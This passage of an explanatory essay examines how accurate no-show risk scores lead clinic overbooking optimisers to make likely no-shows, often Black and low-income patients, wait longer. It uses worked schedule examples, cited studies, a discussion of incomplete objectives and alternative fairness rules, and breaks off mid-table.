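# How risk scores cause harm when a scheduling or allocation optimiser acts on them

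## No-show scores, overbooking and the schedule optimiser

In predictive overbooking, a statistical model estimates how likely each patient is to miss a clinic visit, and the clinic books two patients into the same slot where a miss looks likely. Banks that lend by score work similarly: a model estimates each applicant's risk of default, and a rule then picks the loans to approve. In such systems, the estimates can be correct while the decisions based on them repeatedly burden the same people. Clinics illustrate this well because much of the burden can be measured in minutes.

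### One morning, five patients

*Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a clinic session with five patients and four half-hour slots between 9:00 and 11:00. Patients d and e share the 9:30 slot. Suppose all five arrive on time and each visit takes the full half-hour.

| Appointment | Patient | Sees the doctor at | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
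| 9:00 | a | 9:00 | none |
| 9:30 | d | 9:30 | none |
| 9:30 | e | 10:00 | 30 minutes |
| 10:00 | c | 10:30 | 30 minutes |
| 10:30 | b | 11:00 | 30 minutes |

The delay starts with e and passes to the patients behind, and the doctor finishes at 11:30. If either d or e had stayed at home, nobody would have waited. Patient a never waits, and b waits only if c, d and e all come. In the example c, d and e are Black, and a and b are not. The optimiser put the three patients least likely to come into the shared slot and the slot behind it because that arrangement is the most efficient for the clinic. Nobody sorted the patients by race, but in American records attendance correlates with race.

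That morning, a model predicted attendance, a separate optimiser assigned the slots, and then the patient sat in the waiting room. An optimiser is a procedure that searches the permitted schedules for the one that scores best on a stated formula.

The prediction may have been correct. Suppose e's no-show score, the model's estimate of the probability that e would miss this visit, was 40%. That score is correct if four in ten patients who receive it miss their visits. The other six attend, as e did. Once somebody has labelled these patients high-risk, it is easy to forget that most of them attend.

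The optimiser's objective is usually to minimise schedule cost, a weighted sum of the time patients wait, the time the doctor sits idle and the time the doctor works past closing. The clinic chooses the weights, so it can count a minute of the doctor's idle time ten times as heavily as a minute of a patient's waiting. A minute of waiting counts the same whichever patient waits. When all five patients come, the morning produces 90 minutes of waiting, no idle time and 30 minutes of overtime. When only d and e stay away, it produces 30 minutes of idle time and no waiting or overtime. The optimiser looks for the schedule with the lowest average cost over all the combinations of patients who might come.

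A health system can use the same no-show predictions in different ways. *Development of an evidence-based model for predicting patient, provider, and appointment factors* (2023) describes a rural American health system whose model, built on 1.26 million past appointments, gives every visit in the coming two weeks a score between 0 and 1. A cut-off marks some visits as "at risk", and these are used to recommend overbooking zero, one or two slots per provider per day. The cut-off and the limit of two are decisions about how much crowding to accept, and a better model would not settle them. The health system could also use the scores to call or help at-risk patients without changing the schedule.

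### Why clinics overbook

A no-show is a patient who misses a booked appointment without cancelling in time for the clinic to refill the slot. No-show rates vary widely between places. *Global Predictors of Appointment Non-Adherence in Primary Care Settings* (Jad, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies from eight countries and found rates from 5.2% to 38%, with a median of 14.2%. English hospitals are near the bottom of that range. NHS England's *Hospital Outpatient Activity 2025-26* (2026) reports 8.2 million missed appointments out of 150.3 million, or 5.4%, down from 6.2% in 2019-20. *Understanding No-Show Patterns in Healthcare* (Russotto, Ragusa and colleagues, 2025) found a rate of 5.1% in Turin.

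American safety-net clinics, which take patients whether or not they can pay, have much higher no-show rates. Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, found a rate of 23.0% among 92,457 patients at twelve community clinics in north Texas. At a San Francisco hospital, Blalock, Corona and colleagues (2026), in *Estimated no-show rate from the electronic record strongly correlates with endoscopy no-show*, found that 32.1% of 4,658 patients missed their endoscopy. These rates are only roughly comparable, because the San Francisco figure excludes visits that patients cancelled early, while the Texan and English totals include cancelled visits. The English rate would be about 6.6% if it counted only visits that patients either attended or missed.

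Peng (2023), in *Predicting Patient No-Shows in Community Health Clinics*, describes the St. Thomas Community Health Center in New Orleans, which lost about a quarter of its appointments to no-shows. Even so, a patient who needed care that day might be told the clinic was full. The clinic sent reminders but could not control work schedules, transport or the weather, and it thought better overbooking would let it see more people.

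The contractor's scheduling tool adds up the no-show scores for each hour. Four patients with a 25% risk each add up to one expected no-show, so the provider might book a fifth. If the fifth is certain to come, an average of four patients will arrive, which is as many as the doctor has time for. But the probability that all four of the original patients come is 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, so nearly one such hour in three will have too many patients.

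A clinic can also overbook without scores, by adding extra patients at a flat rate. *Patient no-show predictive model development using multiple data sources* (Huang and Hanauer, 2014) compared flat overbooking with a policy that uses individual predictions. The predictions cut patients' waiting by at least 6%, overtime by 27% and total costs by 3%, so the average patient gains. *Success of automated algorithmic scheduling in an outpatient setting*, a randomised trial with 13 dermatologists and 519 clinic sessions, found a modest rise in productivity when an algorithm recommended the double bookings. The trial's stated objective was to see more patients per session without a greater burden on physicians, and it did not include patients' waiting.

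### What goes into a score, and why people miss visits

Most no-show models use similar predictors. Flagel (2026) reviews fifteen years of this research in *Prediction without intervention* and lists the recurring ones as past no-shows, the time between booking and visit, distance, age and insurance type. Some scores use more, including the one sold by Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, which adds marital status, substance use and past emergency visits.

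Past behaviour is a strong predictor of no-shows. At a joint-replacement clinic, *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows* (2026) found that each extra ten percentage points in a patient's no-show rate at other clinics was associated with about 26% higher odds of missing an appointment. Patients who confirmed their appointment had about a quarter of the odds of missing it compared with those who did not. For a patient who starts at a 20% risk, a no-show rate ten points higher would mean a risk of about 24%, and confirming the appointment would mean a risk of under 6%.

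Records usually show that a patient missed an appointment but not why. The reasons often involve money. In *We're here to help them if they want to come* (2025), hospital staff describe patients with no credit on their travel card, and others who weigh the parking fee against a day's food. This is the staff's impression, but larger datasets are consistent with it. Jad and colleagues include a study of 41,637 patients in the Bronx, New York, where the risk of a missed appointment rose with the number of social needs a patient had, and the need for transport had the strongest link. They also include a comparison from Arizona, where patients missed 5.2% of telemedicine visits and 7.3% of office visits, and disparities narrowed most among Black and Hispanic patients and among those on Medicaid or without insurance. This is roughly what we would expect if the journey mattered, but people who take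 remote appointments may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the journey's effect.

Not every missed appointment is due to hardship. *Follow-up attendance and documented reasons for non-attendance* (2026) examined 302 missed visits in child and adolescent mental health care. Scheduling conflicts accounted for 17.5%, transport for 7.6% and money for 4.0%, but another 7.6% of the patients had improved, and for more than a third no reason was recorded. EMJ's *One in Four Miss NHS Appointments* reports a survey of 2,000 people in England in which 12% had forgotten an appointment at some point. Jad and colleagues nonetheless argue that repeated misses are better understood as a sign of structural constraint than as a failure by the patient. The studies behind this view are observational and of modest to moderate quality, but the view fits the recurring predictors fairly well,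 since insurance type in the United States depends largely on income and employment, and distance matters more to someone without a car.

This is also how race affects the scores. Shanklin and colleagues report that in the United States, low-income patients miss more appointments and Black patients are more likely to have low incomes. NHS England's *Hospital Outpatient Activity 2024-25* shows a racial gap in England too. Black patients missed 9.3% of appointments (23,200 of 250,300 per 100,000 people), and White patients missed 5.0% (10,300 of 206,300). These figures are not adjusted for age or income, and insurance is unlikely to explain the gap because NHS care is free at the point of use. A model can pick up this difference without using race as an input, because a patient's own history of missed appointments already reflects it.

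### What "accurate" means

Accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out right, is a poor measure of a no-show score. Peng points out that if 20% of patients miss their visits, a model that predicts everyone will come is right 80% of the time but useless. Flagel cites a review of 52 publications with reported accuracies from 52% to 99.44%, and does not believe the top of that range. Two other properties matter more for scheduling.

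Discrimination is how well a score ranks people by risk. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the share of all pairs of one patient who missed a visit and one who came in which the patient who missed had the higher score, with ties counted as half. For example, if two patients with scores of 40% and 20% missed their visits and three with scores of 30%, 10% and 10% came, there are six pairs. Five are in the right order and one (20% against 30%) is not, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

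Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed rates. If a no-show score is well calibrated, about 5 of every 50 patients with a score of 10% will miss their appointments, as will about 15 of every 50 with a score of 30%.

A score can have either property without the other. If all 100 patients are given a score of 20%, the expected total of 20 misses is still right, but the AUC drops to 0.5 because the score no longer ranks any patient above another. If the original scores are instead halved to 5% and 15%, the ranking doesn't change, but the clinic expects 10 misses and gets 20. Calibration can also hold on average but fail for particular groups. If 10 patients in each half had missed their appointments, the total would still match, but the score would have overstated the risk of the 30% patients, whom a clinic would double-book.

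For overbooking, discrimination matters mostly for choosing whom to put in the shared slot, and calibration for deciding how many extra patients to book. Results from a San Francisco endoscopy unit show why a clinic has to check both. No-show risk there rose steadily with the score, but Blalock and colleagues found that patients with a score of 10% had a no-show rate of about 29%, so a scheduler who treated the score as the actual probability would have overbooked too little.

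Even well-calibrated scores leave much uncertainty about which patients will miss their appointments. In the example with 5 and 15 misses, every probability is exactly right, yet the AUC is only 0.66, and 35 of the 50 patients with the higher score keep their appointments.

### Two kinds of waiting

Schedule cost counts the minutes between a patient's appointment and the moment the doctor is ready. Patients also wait days or weeks for the appointment itself. The staffing firm AMN Healthcare (2025) found that the average wait for a new-patient appointment in 15 large American metropolitan areas was 31 days, up from 26 in 2022 and 21 in 2004. Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *Physician Appointment Wait Times Climb* (2025) reports that the survey covered 1,391 physician offices across six specialties.

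Overbooking can shorten the wait for an appointment but lengthen the wait in the clinic. A patient given a shared slot sees the doctor this morning, perhaps half an hour late, instead of having to come on another day, and many patients would accept that. *Using overbooking to manage no-shows in an Italian healthcare center* (Parente, Salvatore and colleagues, 2018) treats overbooking as a way to limit the damage that no-shows do to waiting lists. Shorter waits for an appointment may also reduce no-shows, which are more common when the gap between booking and visit is long.

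This is probably the best defence of the practice, and it depends on who gets the earlier dates. If overbooking shortens the list for everyone, a and b benefit as much as c, d and e, but the extra minutes in the waiting room fall mainly on c, d and e. In simulations, Samorani and colleagues found a resulting waiting disparity of about 30% between Black patients and others, measured as the percentage difference between the two groups' average waits in the clinic. Shanklin and colleagues call the predictions behind such schedules technically accurate. How can an accurate score lead to an unfair or harmful result, and at what step does the harm arise?

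## Mathematical models: why the cheapest schedule makes likely no-shows wait

An optimiser can load the waiting onto particular patients even when every score is correct, and the reason lies in the formula for schedule cost. Suppose a minute of a patient's waiting counts as 1, a minute of the doctor's idle time as *a* and a minute of overtime as *b*. The cost of a schedule is then

E[total waiting] + *a* × E[idle time] + *b* × E[overtime]

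E is the average over the possible combinations of patients who attend, using probabilities from the no-show scores. A patient who stays at home doesn't wait, so a 30-minute delay adds only 15 minutes to the expected waiting if the patient's show probability is 0.5, compared with 27 minutes if it is 0.9. Because delays add less expected waiting when they fall on people who probably won't come, the optimal schedule tends to put them there, and those who do come have to wait.

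### Where the formula came from

Early research on clinic schedules mostly ignored no-shows. In *Clinical Appointment Scheduling*, LaGanga and Lawrence (2005) found that only 11 of the 36 articles in a 2003 review of the field allowed for no-shows, and only four adjusted the schedule for them, for instance by overbooking. Shonick and Klein published an early rule in 1977, which was to book enough patients that the expected number of arrivals equals the number the clinic wants to see. The New Orleans scheduling tool does much the same hour by hour. The rule sets the number of patients to book without assigning them to slots, and it does not penalise schedules for hours when too many turn up.

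LaGanga and Lawrence's later models do include costs for waiting and overtime, which are subtracted from the clinic's revenue for the patients it sees. They use a single no-show rate for everybody, so a schedule's value is the same whichever patient gets a bad slot.

That changed when researchers gave each patient a separate no-show probability. Muthuraman and Lawley (2008), in *A stochastic overbooking model for outpatient clinical scheduling with no-shows*, did this for a clinic that books callers one at a time. Zeng, Turkcan and colleagues (2009), in *Clinic scheduling models with overbooking for patients with heterogeneous no-show probabilities*, then looked for the schedule that maximises expected profit when patients differ. Profit here is revenue from arrivals minus a cost for each patient still in the clinic when a slot ends, with a higher cost at closing time. Zacharias and Pinedo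 (2014), in *Appointment Scheduling with No-Shows and Overbooking*, minimised the schedule cost above, but also allowed each patient to have an individual weight.

### Who gets a slot at all

Zeng and colleagues assume one doctor, punctual patients, no walk-ins and service in order of arrival. Visit lengths are random (they follow an exponential distribution), with the same average for everyone. Under these assumptions, they prove that adding one patient to a given slot changes the expected profit by

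show probability × (revenue − expected cost of the extra delay if the patient comes)

The term in brackets depends on the slot and on who is already in the schedule. It doesn't depend on how reliable the new patient is, because a patient who stays away neither brings in revenue nor delays anybody. If two patients compete for the same slot and the term is positive, a patient with a show probability of 0.8 is worth exactly twice as much as a patient with 0.4.

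The model implies that the most profitable schedule never includes a patient while leaving out a more reliable one, since swapping the two would raise the profit. So when more people want appointments than the clinic can profitably book, the likely no-shows go without.

Muthuraman and Lawley's procedure doesn't do this. It puts each caller in the slot that adds most to expected profit and stops when another patient would reduce it. Zeng and colleagues prove that its decision to accept or refuse a caller does not depend on that caller's no-show probability. They treat this as a defect and propose capping the number of likely no-shows in a session. In 100 simulated sequences of calls, with show probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a cap of four or eight always gave a higher expected profit than no cap, and the cap of four did better than the cap of eight.

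In another experiment, a schedule built on each patient's no-show probability earned up to 20% more than one built on the average probability. It also included fewer patients, and more of them were reliable. Some of the gain therefore came from choosing different patients rather than arranging the same patients better.

The more weight a clinic gives to waiting, the stronger the pressure to exclude patients who are likely to miss visits. Zeng and colleagues advise clinics to book few patients with high no-show probabilities when waiting and overtime are weighted heavily. A clinic could raise the weight on waiting out of concern for its patients, and the optimiser would then turn away more of those at highest risk of missing a visit. The formula does not include the days or weeks these patients then spend looking for another appointment.

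### Who sits where

Once the clinic has decided whom to see, the optimiser assigns the slots. Zacharias and Pinedo's *Appointment Scheduling with No-Shows and Overbooking* partly characterises the cheapest schedule for a list of patients known in advance, and gives a rule that orders patients by a single index computed from each patient's characteristics. In Shanklin and colleagues' summary of the result, efficiency is highest when the patients least likely to show up go into an overbooked slot or the slot right after one. Zacharias and Pinedo also offer an approximate method for clinics that have to give each caller a time before they know who else will ring.

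Zeng and colleagues saw a related pattern but didn't prove it. They scheduled nine patients with a show probability of 0.9 and five with 0.4. Their algorithm packed the reliable patients into the early slots and put most of the others later. They attribute this to the high cost of overtime.

In an invented example, a session has three 30-minute slots and four patients, so one slot has to take two patients. Two patients, labelled H, each have a 0.9 probability of showing up, and the other two, labelled L, each have a probability of 0.5. Everyone who comes is punctual, each visit lasts exactly one slot, and patients show up independently of one another.

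The probability that two patients sharing a slot both arrive is the product of their show probabilities, which is 0.25 for two L patients, 0.45 for one of each, and 0.81 for two H patients. Pairing the two L patients therefore makes a collision least likely. The remaining choice is where to put the pair. The table gives the expected totals, in slots.

| Schedule | Waiting | Overtime | Idle time |
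|---|---|---|---|
| H, H, L+L (pair last) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| H, L+L, H (pair in the middle) | 0.475 | 0.225 | 0.425 |
| L+L, H, H (pair first) | 0.6775 | 0.2025 | 0.4025 |

Both L patients come with probability 0.25. When they do and the pair is booked last, one of them waits a slot and the doctor finishes a slot late. If the pair is in the middle, they also delay the H patient after them, who comes with probability 0.9, so expected waiting rises by 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 slots. If that H patient doesn't come, the doctor catches up and finishes on time. If the pair is first, the doctor finishes late only when both L patients and both H patients come, which has probability 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.2025. The second H patient then also waits a slot, so expected waiting rises by a further 0.2025 slots.

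Idle time always averages 0.2 slots more than overtime, because the doctor has three slots and an average of 2.8 visits to fill them, and each visit that runs past closing leaves one more empty slot earlier in the session. So only the sum of the two weights, *a* + *b*, affects which schedule is cheapest.

If all three weights are 1, the cost is 0.95 with the pair last, 1.125 with it in the middle and about 1.28 with it first. Putting the pair last still has the lowest cost whenever *a* + *b* is less than 9, and this holds across all twelve ways to double-book one slot and put one patient in each of the others.

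The break-even value of 9 comes from an H patient's 9-to-1 odds of attending. Suppose the clinic moves an H from before the pair of L patients to after it, and both L patients attend. The H then has a 0.9 chance of attending and waiting one slot, and a 0.1 chance of staying away, which lets the session catch up and saves a slot of overtime and a slot of idle time. The move improves the schedule only if 0.1 × (*a* + *b*) is more than 0.9. For a third L, who is as likely to stay away as to attend, the break-even value is 1. When *a* + *b* is between 1 and 9, the optimiser therefore puts reliable patients before the shared slot and unreliable ones after it, where their absences can absorb the delay.

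This reasoning also gives the pattern that Shanklin and colleagues describe, at least for sessions with one shared slot, no empty slots and fixed visit lengths. The session runs over only if everybody from the shared slot onwards comes. The probability of that is the product of their show probabilities, so it doesn't depend on their order. The waiting does, and it is lowest when the patients least likely to come go first, starting with the shared slot. For example, the patients in the previous section's five-patient morning could have show probabilities of 0.95 for a, 0.85 for b, and 0.5 each for c, d and e. If the weights on idle time and overtime add up to 10, the cheapest such schedule is then a, followed by d and e together, then c, then b, the same as in the previous section.

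### Who does the waiting

Total waiting hides how the burden falls. Here is the average wait, in minutes, for each patient who actually comes.

| Schedule | L | H |
|---|---|---|
| Pair last | 7.5 | 0 |
| Pair in the middle | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| Pair first | 7.5 | about 7.1 |

When an L comes, the other L is there half the time, and each is then equally likely to go second and wait 30 minutes. An L who comes therefore waits 7.5 minutes on average, wherever the pair is in the schedule. Moving the pair to the front nearly equalises the two averages, but only by making H wait. Anyone who judged the schedules by the gap between the averages would prefer the one with the pair first, although it leaves no patient better off than the one with the pair last.

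To shorten L's wait, the clinic has to change who shares the slot. If it books L, L, then H+H, the L patients never wait and an H who comes waits 13.5 minutes on average. But expected waiting and overtime rise to 0.81 slots each, and idle time to 1.01. With all weights at 1, these add up to 2.63, nearly three times the total when the L pair goes last, so an optimiser that minimises the weighted total won't choose this schedule.

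The gap between L and H depends on the weights. When they sum to more than 9, the cheapest schedule puts the pair first, and everybody waits about equally long. This is a realistic case, since a clinic that counts the doctor's idle time ten times as heavily as a patient's waiting is already past the threshold. In a longer session, part of the gap returns because each H patient behind the pair has a one-in-ten chance of clearing the delay for the rest. Ten H patients behind the pair would wait an average of 4.9 minutes, while L's average would still be 7.5.

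### From individual risk to a gap between groups

The example does not include race, income or any other group characteristic. Now suppose that a clinic's patients come in equal numbers from two groups, X and Y. L patients make up 70% of group X and 30% of group Y, and the rest of each group are H. The clinic runs many sessions with the L pair last.

Of every 100 patients booked from group X, 35 of the 70 L patients and 27 of the 30 H patients come. The L patients who come wait 7.5 minutes on average and the H patients don't wait, so the group's average wait is 4.2 minutes. Of every 100 booked from group Y, 15 L patients and 63 H patients come, and their average wait is 1.4 minutes, about a third of group X's.

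The optimiser treats patients with equal scores equally, so an L from group X waits as long as an L from group Y. The gap exists because more of group X's patients are L, and it would exist even if every score were perfectly calibrated. Hiding patients' group from the optimiser can't remove the gap, because group was never one of its inputs.

*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) makes the same argument for any racial group with a higher no-show risk. The invented groups exaggerate the effect. They differ by nearly 200%, compared with about 30% in the paper's simulations.

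Without individual scores, the clinic would in effect choose the pair at random, and the expected wait would no longer depend on a patient's group. But the chance that both patients in the pair come would rise from 0.25 to about 0.48, so with the shared slot last, waiting and overtime would nearly double. The scores avoid this increase, and in this example the waiting that remains falls on the L patients.

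### Random visit lengths, lateness and walk-ins

Visit lengths vary randomly, which can change which patients share a slot. Zeng and colleagues give an example with two slots and three patients, two with a show probability of 0.8 and one with 0.4. A visit lasts one slot on average. Each arrival earns the clinic 10, a patient carried over into the second slot costs it 2, and a patient still there at closing costs it 12.

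They list the expected profit of all 18 possible schedules. The best, at 10.66, books both reliable patients into the first slot and the unreliable one alone into the second. In the runner-up, at 10.59, the unreliable patient shares the first slot with a reliable one. So the likely no-show isn't always double-booked, but in the best schedule this patient still waits longer because their slot comes right after the double-booked one. An average of 0.82 patients remain from the first slot when the second begins, so the unreliable patient, if they come, waits 0.82 of a slot on average, compared with 0.4 for each reliable patient who comes.

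Zeng and colleagues also show that differences between patients make the best schedule harder to find. When every patient has the same probability of showing up, the objective is multimodular, a property similar to convexity for functions on whole numbers, so a schedule that no small change can improve is the best one. With two or more different probabilities, the objective is no longer multimodular, and a search can get stuck on a schedule that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Real scheduling software may therefore follow the theoretical pattern only loosely.

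*Stochastic Appointment Scheduling with Patient-and-Time-Dependent Probability Distributions* (Khalilpourazari and Hashemi Doulabi, 2026) uses a more realistic model. Visit lengths depend on the patient's health, while arrival times and no-show probabilities depend on the patient and the time of the appointment. The model goes through the session patient by patient, computing the probability of each possible finishing time. If a patient comes, the visit starts once both patient and doctor are ready and lasts a random time. If not, the doctor is free at the appointment time or when the previous visit ends, whichever is later. The model multiplies the cost of each patient's waiting by the probability that they show up, so making a likely no-show wait still adds little to the total cost.

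Khalilpourazari and Hashemi Doulabi tested the model on simulated sessions with 10 to 14 patients. They weighted idle time 1, 5 or 10 times as heavily as waiting time, and overtime one and a half times as heavily as idle time. They then removed information about no-shows and measured how much worse the schedules became.

| What the scheduler knows about no-shows | Average total cost |
|---|---|
| Nothing (expects everyone to come) | 208 |
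| One rate for all patients and times | 92 |
| Rates by patient only | 83 |
| Rates by time only | 75 |
| Rates by patient and time | 69 |

The reported saving is 67% compared with a schedule that expects everyone to come, but 25% compared with one that uses the same no-show rate for everybody. Compared with a schedule that already accounts for how no-shows vary with the time of the appointment, telling patients apart saves a further 8%. That 8% matters most here, because the gap between groups comes from telling patients apart. It might be larger or smaller in a real clinic, since the differences between patients in these tests are random draws. The average patient does benefit, as the cost of waiting falls by about half when the schedule uses rates by patient and time instead of one rate for everybody. But the results are totals for whole sessions, with no breakdown of who waited.

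These tests can't establish whether lateness makes the disparity worse, because in ordinary traffic the simulated patients arrive 5 to 25 minutes early on average, with little variation around each patient's own average. Lateness could well worsen it, since Shanklin and colleagues report that low-income patients in the United States are also more likely to arrive late.

Neither Zeng and colleagues' model nor the 2026 model includes walk-ins. Walk-ins would probably weaken the case for double-booking, because they can fill the gaps that no-shows leave. They could also lengthen waits in an overbooked session by filling gaps the doctor would have used to catch up.

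The effect of no-shows on cost also depends on how crowded the session is. When Khalilpourazari and Hashemi Doulabi cut every no-show probability by a fifth, average costs fell by about 10%. But with 14 patients in 150 minutes and idle time weighted at 10, the same change raised the cost from 159 to 204, mostly through overtime, because a session that full works only if some patients stay away. Zeng and colleagues advise clinics to put reducing no-shows ahead of overbooking. This result suggests that a clinic that overbooks first will have to make its schedule less crowded as attendance improves.

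The 2026 model's biggest limitation here is that the order of patients is fixed. The optimiser chooses the times but can't move a likely no-show behind somebody else, and the fixed order can change who waits. In an example with one H and one L, each visit lasts one slot, idle time is weighted the same as waiting, and overtime is ignored. If L has to go first, booking H at the same time adds 0.45 slots of expected waiting, while giving H a separate slot adds 0.5 slots of expected idle time. The optimiser therefore double-books, and H waits whenever both come. If H has to go first, giving L a separate slot adds only 0.1 slots of expected idle time, so L gets one and never waits.

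Likely no-shows are therefore disadvantaged only when the optimiser can assign patients to particular slots, as it can in the predictive overbooking that Samorani and colleagues describe.

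## Mathematical models: what the objective counts and what it could count instead

The optimiser gives likely no-shows the bad slots because that minimises schedule cost. A clinic could choose to minimise something else.

### Two value judgements in the weighted sum

Any weighted sum of waiting, idle time and overtime sets how much the patients' time counts relative to the doctor's, and better attendance data can't settle what that ratio should be. In the four-patient example, L patients come half the time and H patients nine times in ten. With all three weights at 1, the lowest total, 0.95, came from putting both L patients in the last of three slots. If the clinic opened a fourth slot and booked everyone separately, nobody would wait, but the doctor would be idle for 1.2 slots on average. The total would then be 1.2, so the optimiser would still double-book. The four-slot schedule would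 have the lower total only if a minute of a patient's time counted for more than two minutes of the doctor's.

It also makes no difference to the sum who waits. One patient waiting an hour counts the same as sixty patients waiting a minute each, and the total is the same whether the hour falls on a different patient each time or on the same patient at every visit. *Robust Appointment Scheduling with Waiting Time Guarantees* (Bauerhenne, Kolisch and Schulz, 2024) notes that researchers have long known that weighted sums can leave some people with excessive waits. Raising the weight on everybody's waiting doesn't correct this, because as long as the clinic has only three slots, a higher weight strengthens the case for putting the L pair last. Zacharias and Pinedo's model allows a separate weight for each patient, but somebody then has to decide whose waiting should count more.

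### What happens to things an objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a general theory of incomplete objectives. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent them from all increasing together. The person gives a machine a fixed objective that covers only some of the attributes, and the machine maximises it.

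Their example is a content recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer's utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, for a utility of 16, but its objective includes only revenue and engagement. As the machine shifts resources towards those two, utility can rise to 20, with all four at 5, but it falls as the shift continues. If no attribute can fall below zero, the machine ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and nothing for the other two, which gives a utility of 14.1, lower than at the start.

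Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources for an attribute in the objective.

Omitted attributes can fall to their minimum without leaving the total lower than it began. If diversity and well-being couldn't fall below 4, for example, the recommender would end with a total of about 19.7, which is higher than its starting total. The paper's main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The minimum of an omitted attribute has to be low enough, and moving far enough in any direction has to lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than any chosen level of utility. The second condition holds, for instance, when each attribute brings less and less benefit for the resources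 it uses, under a few technical assumptions.

A clinic meets these conditions only in part, because the schedule cost already includes waiting. If each patient's wait is a separate attribute, the formula includes all of them and the theorem doesn't apply. The formula could still be wrong in how it adds the waits together.

The theorem doesn't apply when the omitted attribute is how evenly the waiting is spread. It requires that providing the attribute always uses up something the optimiser could use elsewhere, and spreading the waiting evenly doesn't always do that. If the theorem did apply, the optimiser would make waits as uneven as possible, but for the four patients it makes them nearly equal once idle time and overtime are weighted heavily enough.

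The harm in a single session is also limited, because with four patients and half-hour visits, nobody can wait longer than 90 minutes, even if the clinic books all four at once. In the model, one person both sets the objective and suffers from what it leaves out. In a clinic, managers set the objective and patients wait, so a formula could capture everything the managers want and still be bad for patients.

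The theorem fits better where the formula omits something entirely. Zeng and colleagues' profit formula puts no value on access, and the likely no-shows it excludes from a full session get the minimum access, which is no appointment.

An objective can also include the right things but give one of them the wrong value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a constructed example in which an agent can pursue a goal worth M, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the designer mistakenly assigns a reward of just M/20 to an intermediate state on the way to the goal, the agent earns the most by staying there and never pursuing the goal. A full schedule is also a means to an end, since its value comes from the care that patients receive.

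Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that the machine hold the omitted attributes constant while it improves the rest, or that the person keep revising the objective as circumstances change. Revision alone works only if the machine moves slowly relative to the revisions and doesn't waste resources. To use either remedy, a clinic would have to measure who waits. It could then forbid any new schedule that lengthens the waits of likely no-shows, and review the objective's weights every month.

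### A 2026 system that leaves out waiting

*Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Amalina and An, March 2026) describes software trained to handle appointment requests as they come in. In reinforcement learning, the software tries out decisions, in this case in a simulated clinic, and adjusts itself towards those that earn more reward. The reward is a weighted sum of three scores for each slot, none of which counts waiting in the clinic.

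| Objective | Score for a slot |
|---|---|
| Effective slot utilisation | 1 if exactly one patient comes, 0 if nobody or two patients come |
| Double-show avoidance | 1 if only one patient comes to a double-booked slot, 0 if both do |
| Attendance balance | 1 minus the distance between the expected number of arrivals and one, with a minimum of 0 |

The simulated clinic drew on 101,532 appointments from 2018 at a large healthcare provider in the Middle East. Amalina and An trained ten versions with different weights. Nine of them produced fairly large gains for the clinic, with exactly one arrival in 76% to 79% of slots, compared with 64% when the clinic never double-booked and 68% to 71% when it double-booked everyone above a fixed no-show score. The tenth version, weighted only to avoid double shows, reached 64%.

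The model explicitly excludes waiting after arrival. Its scores penalise collisions, which cause much of the waiting, but they are calculated separately for each slot. In the four-patient example, the L pair therefore earns the same reward whether it is first, in the middle or last, although total expected waiting is 2.7 times as high when it is first as when it is last. The attendance balance score is perfect for two patients who each come half the time, because one arrival is expected, but only 0.2 for two H patients. In Amalina and An's own analysis, a high no-show score was the strongest influence towards double-booking.

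The software can also reject a request, but it is meant to do so only when no suitable slot remains. In the tests it scheduled every request, about 1,378 in each 14-day run, so the results don't show which patients it would reject if the clinic were full. The three scores apply only to slots, so they would not include the loss to a rejected patient.

All the results are totals or averages for the whole clinic. The records include age, gender and preferred language, so Amalina and An could have reported how often each group was double-booked, but they didn't. They list waiting time among the outcomes to study in future work.

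### Five other rules

Researchers have proposed several ways to make an optimiser take account of who waits. In the table, a patient's wait means their average wait if they attend, without the discount that schedule cost applies to likely no-shows.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Worst-off group | Minimise the largest of the groups' average waits |
| Worst-off individual | Minimise the largest of the patients' waits |
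| Capped gap | Keep the difference between any two groups' average waits below *d* minutes |
| Guaranteed maximum | Keep every actual wait below *T* minutes in every scenario the clinic plans for |
| Lexicographic min-max | Minimise the largest wait, then the second largest without raising the largest, and so on |

With any of these rules, the clinic still has to count or limit idle time and overtime. Otherwise the optimiser could eliminate waiting by booking patients hours apart.

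When the groups are defined by race, the worst-off group rule becomes the race-aware objective. It targets the disparity directly, and making the better-off group wait longer does not by itself improve the objective. Samorani and colleagues report that it removed the racial gap at a similar schedule cost, which their race-unaware methods could not do. But a group's average can hide long waits for some of its members. The rule can also treat two patients with the same no-show score differently because of their race, which some people will find unfair even if it equalises the averages.

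The Rawlsian rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, protects the worst-off individual and requires no information about race. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness* (2022) writes it as maximising the smallest benefit that anyone receives. Its weakness is that it leaves out everyone except the worst-off person. In the four-patient example, the longest expected wait is 7.5 minutes wherever the L pair goes, so the rule ranks those three schedules equally.

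Lexicographic min-max breaks such ties by the next-longest wait. The table compares this rule with one that ranks schedules by the gap between the average L wait and the average H wait.

| Schedule | Patients' waits in minutes, longest first | Lexicographic rank | Gap in minutes | Gap rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, H, L+L | 7.5, 7.5, 0, 0 | 1 | 7.5 | 3 |
| H, L+L, H | 7.5, 7.5, 7.5, 0 | 2 | 3.75 | 2 |
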